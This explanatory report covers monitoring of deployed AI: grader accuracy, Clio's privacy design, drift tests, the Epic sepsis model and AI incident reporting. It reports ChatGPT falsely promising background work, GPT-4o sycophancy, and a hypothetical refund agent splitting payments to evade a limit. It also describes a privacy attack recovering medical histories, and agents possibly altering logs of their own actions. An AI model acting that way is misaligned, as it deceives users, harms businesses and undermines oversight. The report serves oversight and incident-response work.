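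The team could save effort by labelling 1,000 of the flagged replies. They could then estimate that the grader had caught roughly 900 faults, give or take 190, which is a useful minimum for the total. They still would not know how many faults the grader missed, because those are scattered among the unflagged replies at about one in 9,900. A grader like this is more useful for finding examples of rare faults than for measuring how common they are. It does much better with common faults, and if 10% of replies were faulty, 91% of its flags would be correct.

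Labelling is expensive, so a team may want to keep using old labels after it updates the model. Suppose the new model writes in a slightly different style, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1% while the true fault rate stays at 0.1%. With the error rates from the old labels, the formula gives a fault rate of 0.21%, and the team may roll back a harmless update because faults seem to have doubled.

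In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar effect when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. He measured a grader's quality as its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. One grader scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but 0.09 on the second's. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of labels produced a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model before sharing labels between them.

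A grader may also have the same blind spots as the model it judges. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a grader from a different model family, which should reduce the problem, but people still have to check the grader. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, ask "who audits the auditor?" and want audits to state their uncertainty. The labelled samples provide the information needed to state it.

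### Searching for unforeseen faults

A grader needs instructions on what counts as a fault, and OpenAI's release tests did not check for sycophancy. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search that starts from users' reactions instead. An OpenAI reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations and looks for those where the user's mood gets worse. It then considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and groups the problems it finds by theme.

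In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user ran it and lost all their data. A grader that read only the code might have found nothing wrong, but the user's next message made the mistake obvious. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly said it would finish work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

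Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood therefore helps to find violations, but Sheahan does not report how common either the violations or the mood changes were. If, for example, the mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, searching only that 5% would find violations at about twice the overall rate but miss about 90% of all violations.

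Some faults please users. Someone who enjoys flattery will not become upset by it, so this method could easily have missed the GPT-4o failure. Correct replies can also annoy people. In early results from an Oxford group's study of Claude, users tended to push back when the model refused or disagreed with them. OpenAI avoids one danger by not training its models to improve users' mood. Such training would reward flattery and also weaken the signal.

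In one test, the method found differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that matched public feedback and release notes. This shows that it can detect real changes, though these were already known. In another test, against human experts' labels, newer models detected problems more accurately than older ones. But problems are rarer in live use than they were in that test, so a larger share of live flags would be false alarms.

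### Clio and the privacy of conversations

Reading users' conversations, even to find faults, intrudes on their privacy. Anthropic built Clio to show its staff broad patterns without anyone having to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* how it works:

1. A Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
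2. The system groups conversations with similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. A further check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining groups under broader headings for staff to explore.

Because Clio starts from the conversations rather than from a list of known faults, it can reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. It exposed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. Each conversation could look harmless alone, but the pattern across accounts was clear, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Staff also use Clio to find harmless conversations that the company's safety filters wrongly flag and harmful ones that the filters miss.

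In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Sorting conversations by topic is much easier than deciding whether an answer was correct, so the result is weak evidence of how well Clio finds faults. Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations to run, so a service with 100 million conversations a day could analyse them all for about $49,000 a day, or a sample for far less.

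Clio protects privacy through several imperfect layers of safeguards, without a mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues report that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative based on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues consider such guarantees hard to apply to detailed written summaries.

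In 2026 Anthropic opened the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to three outside research teams. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only grouped results. One team, at Stanford, found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved people delegating tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, so errors in those answers could do damage.

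The pilot also showed that results are harder to check when nobody reads the conversations. The results depend on how researchers word their questions, and researchers cannot look at the original conversations to see whether the groups make sense. They had to test their questions on WildChat, whose public conversations are more casual than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the results from one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

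The appendix also warns that Claude, when asked what went wrong in each conversation, will find something wrong even where the model behaved well. The resulting groups greatly overstate how often the model fails. Anthropic recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable", and the same advice applies to any model grader.

Before releasing results from Clio, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from them. The specialists could not identify any users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that this audit set aside attacks like theirs. On a local copy of Clio, they recovered medical histories from up to 65% of the artificial medical conversations they targeted. Anthropic had considered such attacks but judged them too difficult in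 practice to be a serious risk.

The experiment shows that several layers of protection can fail together. It used a copy of the system and invented patients, so it does not show that anyone's history has leaked. Still, the failure is a good reason for Anthropic to publish results only from larger groups, as it now plans to do. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that any such measure will be enough without a formal guarantee.

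### Does monitoring work?

There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in live production. Of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' November 2026 review, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled settings, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

The evidence is weakest for generative AI, the field with the newest tools. Of the 50 sources that covered it, 33 were websites for monitoring tools. One vendor reported that more than 4,000 teams used its product, and another that its product had monitored more than 10 billion inferences. These figures show that the tools are popular, but not how many faults they caught or missed.

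A tool that has not been evaluated may still work. Monitoring clearly catches some problems, such as missing data and overloaded servers, and the Keeta team used an automated search of live conversations to find failures, then trained its model to avoid them. But most published evaluations measure whether a tool detects technical changes or runs quickly, and few measure whether users are better off.

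Naveed and colleagues found that tools now raise alerts automatically, but people still do most of the diagnosis. The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, was that faults are hard to trace. No source covered monitoring of all five layers, and only eight covered four. A team may therefore see that its chatbot's answers have become worse but be unable to tell whether the data, the model or a server is the cause. Anthropic had the same difficulty in August 2025, when three faults produced different symptoms at once.

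Teams could test their monitoring by introducing faults on purpose, as Naveed and colleagues recommend. In a copy of the service, they could corrupt some data, break a tool or send requests to the wrong server, and see whether anyone noticed and found the cause. They could also mix known bad replies into those a grader reads, to estimate how many it catches. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, but these tests would still be better evidence that monitoring works than a vendor's number of customers.

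### Who does the checking?

Checking a released system costs money, and a company's competitors may choose not to do it. Graders and long agent tasks use computing power, and experts' time costs even more. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies may skip monitoring because of its cost, and that vendors have little reason to build it unless customers will pay. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that competition also pushes developers to release models quickly and neglect careful evaluation. Their position paper does not measure this effect, but the incentive is clear, since a company that looks hard for faults will find more than a competitor that does not, and may look worse as a result.

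Companies can reduce the cost by checking all of the riskiest conversations and a random sample of ordinary ones, though someone has to decide in advance which conversations are risky. A bank, for example, might have a grader read every conversation about a disputed payment but only one in a hundred about opening hours.

Responsibility is also often split between the company that builds a model and the one that uses it. For health products, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that the developer monitor changes in performance and stability, while the adopting organisation monitors how the product affects patients and clinical work. This split makes sense because only the hospital can see what happened to the patient. But neither party can see the whole system. When Nubank's agent stopped looking up customer data after a change of model, OpenAI had no reason to regard that as a fault,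 since only Nubank knew that the agent was supposed to look it up. A company using a model may also see its results get worse without knowing that the developer has changed the model.

The two companies could exchange information, but Rao and colleagues report that privacy law and promises to business customers may prevent it. Published research does not provide this information either, because Clio's studies, the outside groups' studies and OpenAI's replay of old conversations all excluded traffic from businesses that build their own products on a model. A deployer like Nubank therefore has to do most of its own checking.

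When people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer receives no record of its use and cannot withdraw a faulty version. One participant in the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Deployers can still monitor them. Keeta, for example, runs its own copy of an open model and watches it closely. But when an individual runs a model on a laptop, probably nobody except that person will notice a fault. In that case, the developer's main opportunity to find faults is before release, when the evidence is most limited.

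Companies that check a system after release can also be accused of using the public as unpaid testers. The usual reply is that they can release it in stages. Suppose an update harms someone in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the service handles a million conversations a day. Over two days, a full release would harm about 200 people, while a release to 1% of users would harm about two. But the team could easily overlook two cases and release the update to everyone, which would then harm about 100 people a day.

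For some systems, a silent trial offers more protection. A hospital can run a diagnostic model on real patients' data without showing doctors the results, then compare the model's answers with what happened to the patients. The model cannot influence anyone's treatment during the trial, but the hospital learns nothing about how doctors would respond to its advice. To learn that, the hospital eventually has to let some doctors use the model.

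The charge is fair when a company could have found the fault before release, as OpenAI could have done by testing GPT-4o for sycophancy. It is weaker when the fault depends on live conditions that no test could reproduce. Even then, staged release only limits how many people are exposed, and they have usually not agreed to take part.

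## How can real deterioration be told from noise?

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model uses the patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when the risk is high. Its measured accuracy will vary from week to week even if nothing is wrong, because the patients are different. But a fall in accuracy could also mean that the patient population, the disease or the hospital's way of working has changed. If staff confuse chance variation with real change, they may switch off a good model or keep trusting a bad one.

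### What can change

Let X be a patient's inputs, Y whether the patient develops sepsis, and P probability. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds of change. The examples of older patients and a new microbe come from *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025).

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
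|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X) | The hospital admits more elderly patients, but the risk at each age is the same |
| Label shift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | P(X given Y) | Sepsis becomes more common, but patients who have it show the same signs |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X), the relation between inputs and outcome | P(X) | A new microbe is especially severe in children, so the same readings now mean more danger |

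Label shift can change a measure of accuracy even if the model treats every patient as before. Suppose the model alerts on 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If 2% of patients have sepsis, 11% of the alerts are correct. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with sepsis to 7%, 31% of the alerts are correct. Staff might think the model has improved, then that it has failed when the outbreak ends. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models that avoids this mistake. It takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether the model's scores still separate good loans from bad ones as strongly as before.

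A detected shift may also be harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital that admits more young adults, whose sepsis risk is usually easier to predict. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore argue that a monitor should react only when errors have risen by more than a chosen amount. They tested image classifiers on altered pictures and found that the harm was hard to judge from how the pictures looked. Of several alterations to handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently reduced accuracy, although a person could still read it easily. Of three levels of fog added to photographs, only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

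*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them. But the hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, though the study did not measure accuracy. Pausing the alerts was still reasonable, since even correct alerts do little good if nobody has time to answer them.

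With concept drift, by contrast, outcomes can change while the inputs look the same, as in the earlier example of landlords' tax audits. If the new microbe arrives, children's temperatures and blood tests may look as they did last year while more of those children develop sepsis. The hospital can then detect the change only by finding out what happened to the patients.

### How much data a comparison needs

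A company that compares this week's complaints with last week's needs enough ratings to distinguish a fault from chance. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in its worst hour. If 2% of rated replies normally drew complaints and the fault doubled that rate among the requests it affected, the overall rate would have risen from 2% to only 2.016% at first and to 2.32% in the worst hour.

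The company also has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. At 5% significance, it has a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the fault. For complaint rates p₁ and p₂, the number of ratings needed in each period is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting the larger fault takes about 32,000 ratings per period, and detecting the smaller one takes about 12 million. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a fault that affects one-twentieth as many requests takes nearly 400 times as much data to detect.

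Comparing the right groups can remove the need for most of that data. If the company compared ratings by type of server, the misrouted requests would have a complaint rate of 4%, against 2% for the rest, and about 1,100 ratings from each group would be enough to detect the difference. But it is hard to know which groups to compare. A company that tries servers, countries, languages and times of day runs many tests, and each one can raise a false alarm.

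### Why daily tests mislead

Repeating the same test every day also produces false alarms. If a team runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated for long enough.

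*Who Drifted* (2026) evaluated a common test that compares a moving window of recent results with a baseline, using streams of ratings from two public datasets. The test ran at the 5% significance level after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. On streams that did change, some of its apparent detections came before the change. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms on only 3% of the unchanged streams.

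The team could make each test stricter. Running 100 tests at the 0.05% level keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but detecting the larger fault would then take about 77,000 ratings per period instead of 32,000. The team would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried corrections that allow unlimited testing by making each test stricter than the last, but found that these corrections detected less than methods designed for unlimited testing.

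### A test that can run continuously

One such method works like a bet against the model. Suppose the hospital follows every patient the model did not flag. It records a loss L of 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 otherwise, and tolerates an average loss m of 2%. The score starts at 1. After each patient, the hospital calculates:

new score = old score × [1 + b(L − m)]

The number b is the size of the bet. The hospital must fix it before seeing the patient's outcome and keep it small enough that the score cannot become negative. The hospital raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 1/a, where a is the highest chance of a false alarm it will accept.

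If each patient's expected loss is at most m, the score cannot grow on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a game whose odds never favour the player. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £100 would end with more than £1 on average, which is impossible at those odds. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to a, so the hospital can check the score after every patient for as long as it likes.

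With b = 5 and a = 0.01, each missed case multiplies the score by 5.9, each correct result multiplies it by 0.9, and the alarm comes at 100. Three missed cases among the first nine patients would be enough. If the true rate of missed cases is 10%, the average growth in the logarithm of the score is:

0.1 × ln 5.9 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.083 per patient

Reaching 100 requires growth of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the alarm comes after roughly 56 patients.

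The size of the bet determines which faults the test can detect. With b = 5, the score tends to shrink unless the true rate exceeds about 5.6%, so a rise from 2% to 3% would probably never raise the alarm. With b = 0.5, the test would detect that rise after about 2,100 patients, but would take about 150 to detect a rate of 10%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) recommends combining several bets. If the hospital averaged the two scores, the same limit on false alarms would hold. The alarm would come after about 64 patients at a rate of 10%, and about 2,400 at 3%.

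A long healthy period can also delay the alarm, because the score keeps falling while the model works well. After 1,000 patients at the tolerated rate of 2%, the score with b = 5 would need about 820 patients at a rate of 10% to climb back to 1. The remedy is to start a new score with every patient and raise the alarm when the sum of the scores reaches a threshold. This version guarantees less, because it will eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 20,000, at least 20,000 patients will pass, on average, before the first false alarm. A rate of 10% would usually raise the alarm within about 120 patients, however long the model had been working well.

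### How well do these tests work?

Podkopaev and Ramdas use the idea to compare a model's error rate after release with its rate before. They calculate a cautiously high estimate of the old rate from held-out cases, then update a cautiously low estimate of the new rate after each case or batch. They raise an alarm when the low estimate exceeds the high one by more than a chosen tolerance. In one simulation, they tolerated an increase of 5 percentage points, and with 1,000 held-out cases the high estimate was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With the same settings, a hospital that measured an error rate of 10% before release would get an alarm only on strong evidence that the rate had passed about 17.5%. More held-out cases would reduce the 2.5-point margin.

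The method allows the data to keep changing. In another simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps, and the test consistently detected the harm. But the test needs the true outcomes, and a doctor may have to review a patient's whole record to determine one.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer true outcomes. Another model guesses the outcomes of many cases, and a small sample with known outcomes is used to estimate how far those guesses bias the error rate. Subtracting the bias keeps the limit on false alarms valid even if the guesses are poor, though poor guesses do not speed up detection. In tests on images, language models and a telecommunications system, the method gave earlier warnings than existing methods. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered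 Inference* (2026) presents a software library that applies a similar method to weekly batches of live traffic. The library's guarantee is approximate, so each batch needs enough human labels.

WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, tracks how unusual new cases are rather than the error rate. It ranks each new case against earlier ones, for example by the size of the model's error. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and WATCH tests whether this still holds by simulating bets against it. When the mix of inputs changes, it gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. The hospital can then admit more young adults without setting off an alarm.

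A separate monitor that tracks only the inputs helps find the cause of an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, the new patients are probably too unlike the earlier ones for the reweighting to work. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and outcome has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method on real datasets, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The table gives the average number of cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The last two columns are for versions that restart repeatedly and guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms instead.

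| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast without restarting, but it lost most of that advantage when restarting was used. WATCH also has a somewhat easier task, because it needs evidence only that something unexpected has changed, not that the error rate has passed a limit. Prinster and colleagues later corrected one of their theorems, which had omitted a necessary assumption. They say the correction does not affect the experiments.

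The guarantees hold only if the data meet the assumptions behind them, and real data may not. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran one family of continuous tests on real streams of forecasts, and the tests raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. The automatic response to these alarms made the forecasts worse. The paper recommends running any monitor on data known to be healthy and publishing its false alarm rate. That would be a sensible requirement for any product sold with a mathematical guarantee. Farran's own monitor did well against established methods on a standard benchmark, but it was much slower to detect changes that affected only some kinds of input. A hospital would likewise be slow to detect that its model was failing if it failed only for children.

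### A proposal for hospitals

Dolin and colleagues argue that statistical monitoring should be standard for medical AI. They would first test whether patients' data, or the relation between data and outcomes, had changed since before release. If so, they would test whether performance had fallen by more than doctors consider acceptable. The hospital would then look for the worst-affected groups, collect more outcomes for them and adjust the model. Dolin and colleagues cover only predictive models and leave language models for later work.

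Dolin and colleagues' proposal distinguishes a change in the patient population from a deterioration in the model, which hospitals had to do quickly when COVID-19 arrived. But many of the tests it lists, such as the t-test, are designed for a single comparison, so a hospital that ran them every month would still need to correct for repeated testing. Dolin and colleagues criticise methods like WATCH because patients at the same hospital, or in the same season, are not independent. Their own tests assume independence within each period, so an outbreak could make their results misleading too.

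Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The review covered public approval summaries for 692 devices, of which 62 included a prospective surveillance study. A manufacturer might have a plan that its summary leaves out, so the true share could be higher. Hospitals do somewhat more monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuous checks for drift.

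### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a medical model performing worse in use than its developer reported may not involve deterioration. Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

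The model raised alerts in 18% of the hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but they were just 7% of all patients with sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's accuracy figures and Michigan's largely to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted onset from the moment a doctor acted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a doctor had intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its measured accuracy could come from doctors already suspecting an infection. The model may never have been as useful as Epic's figures implied, and monitoring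 only for changes since its introduction would have missed the problem.

In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The revised model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients.

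The new version is clearly better, but it still raises many false alarms. When set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it was right about only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases varied between hospitals from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold that works at one may be wrong for another. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still used the original.

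### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A good sepsis model can appear to get worse because doctors act on its alerts. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without extra treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. It is therefore right about 30% of the patients it flags and catches 60% of the cases. Now suppose the doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 cases. The hospital's records will show:

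| | Developed sepsis | Did not develop sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The model now seems to be right about only 15% of the patients it flags and to catch 43% of cases, although its predictions have not changed. A continuous test of its alerts could correctly detect that recorded errors had risen, and the hospital might then switch off a model that had just prevented 30 cases of sepsis.

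Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When extra treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the share of alerts that seemed correct fell by about 65% and the share of cases caught by about 40%, with no change in the model. They show how to correct the first figure:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (cases prevented ÷ alerts)

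In the example, this is 15% + (30 ÷ 200) = 30%. The hospital can count its alerts, but it has to estimate how many cases it prevented by comparing treated and untreated patients, after adjusting for everything that affects both treatment and outcome. If sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, and the records do not fully capture how sick they are, the estimate will be wrong. The correction worked well in the simulations, where Ansari and colleagues controlled how the treatment worked.

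Results for unflagged patients do not need this correction if the model affects care only through its alerts. In the example, 5% of them develop sepsis whether or not doctors act on the alerts, so they are a good group to test continuously, provided that nurses do not start paying less attention to patients without an alert.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. But the hospitals had already been acting on the old version's alerts, so the comparison cannot show how much alerts in general had raised the rate.

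The most direct solution is to hide the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes. Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model, since those patients may get worse care. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals could not do without their alerts. A hospital can more easily run a silent trial before it introduces a model, which also gives it a baseline unaffected by the model's advice.

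## How are incidents recorded, investigated and reported?

When a hospital finds that its sepsis model is failing, other hospitals with the same model need to know. Incident reporting can get that information to them, or to a developer or regulator who can act on it. People first have to agree on which events to report, and the definitions in use cover very different ones.

### What counts as an incident?

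Suppose a shop lets an AI agent pay refunds of up to £100 and requires a manager's approval for anything larger. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as the agent's power to pay out money with nobody checking. A flaw is a particular defect that makes harm more likely. The shop's payment software is flawed because it checks the size of each payment but not the total for the order.

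In one month, the agent gets round the limit 40 times by splitting a larger refund into smaller payments. A bookkeeper notices 38 of these and cancels them before any money leaves. The other two go to customers with false claims, and the shop loses £300. An incident involves harm or a crossed limit, and a near miss is an event that almost became one. Some definitions leave out the part about limits, which changes the count:

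| Definition of an incident | Incidents | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 2 | 38 |
| Harm or a crossed limit | 40 | 0 |
| "Serious incident" in EU law | 0 | Not counted |

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines incidents involving AI agents broadly. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI. A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator has imposed, even if the event affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

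All 40 split refunds would be control incidents if the shop considered them significant. It might be a near miss if the agent planned to split a refund but a monitor stopped it before it made a payment. If a fraudster had hidden instructions in a message to make the agent split refunds, the guidance would not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary had directed them.

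A control incident, which an AI system causes, also differs from a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. The split refunds involve no break-in, so a company that looks only for cyberattacks could miss all 40.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. With only the two losses on record, the shop might blame dishonest customers and never examine its payment software. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes the same point about advanced AI. Near misses can show investigators what repeatedly comes close to failing, which they can't learn from a single accident.

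### From detection to changed tests

The federal guidance groups its ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Ordinary cybersecurity teams work through similar stages. In the abstract of his talk at a NIST workshop in May 2026, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that each stage needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent. The shop's refunds show some of the reasons.

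The bookkeeper's discovery starts the investigation. In other cases the first warning comes from outside, so the guidance recommends a reporting channel for affected third parties. The shop then has to stop the payments without destroying evidence, which it can do by turning off the agent's access to the payment tool. If staff instead update the model or clear the agent's working files, they may never find out what happened.

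The evidence should include:

- the conversations and every tool call, with the tool's response;
- the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools;
- the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words;
- the order records as they stood at the time.

According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs. These matter more for an agent than for a tax calculator, because an agent with wide access might be able to alter the record of its own actions.

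Next, the team reconstructs the events in order. The records show that each time the agent tried to pay a large refund, the payment tool rejected it with the message "Amount too high. Try a smaller amount." In some cases the agent then tried a smaller amount. A transcript of only the customer's messages and the agent's replies would have left out these exchanges with the tool.

The error message is a plausible root cause, but the team still has to test it. Replaying a conversation once shows little, because the agent may act differently each time. Suppose the team replays the conversations many times, and the agent splits the refund in 30% of runs with the original message but in 1% when the message is changed to "Ask a manager to approve this refund". This would be good evidence that the message caused most of the failures. The agent's own explanation would be much weaker evidence, because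 a model can produce a convincing explanation unrelated to what caused its behavior.

The finding might change how the shop classifies the events. Its own software had prompted the agent to try a smaller amount, so someone could argue that the agent was following an instruction. This is a good reason to record near misses and doubtful cases early and classify them later.

The shop rewrites the message and changes the payment software to check the total for each order. A unit test can establish that the software change works. But the agent may still look for ways around other limits, for example by issuing several vouchers, so the team adds simulated cases with different tools and limits to its offline evaluation. By the rule of three, the team needs about 1,500 independent runs without a failure to support a claim that the agent breaks a limit in fewer than 1 in 500 such cases.

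The guidance recommends verifying and strengthening the agent's containment before it handles payments again. The shop should also search older records for refunds that the bookkeeper missed. If the shop's incident report includes the new tests, other deployers can run them on their own agents.

The model's developer would also want to know about the agent's habit, but only the shop has the payment records. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as a subject that needs more work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

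### Who must report, and when?

Until recently, few laws required anyone to report an AI incident. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since passed their own. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has an older reporting order for crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

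| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Confidentiality rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disrupted critical infrastructure | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | Confidentiality rules apply |
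| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; for imminent risks, an appropriate public authority | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | No general duty to publish reports |
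| NHTSA crash order | Vehicle and equipment manufacturers, and operators | Crash soon after the automated system was in use, with a listed outcome | 5 days for the more serious crashes; monthly for other crashes of self-driving vehicles | NHTSA | NHTSA publishes crash data |

Illinois's SB 315 will also set a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Most of these deadlines start when a company learns of the event, so a company that takes two months to detect an incident can still report it on time. One of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 had gone undetected for roughly that long. Without monitoring, a short deadline does little good and may even give companies an incentive not to look for incidents.

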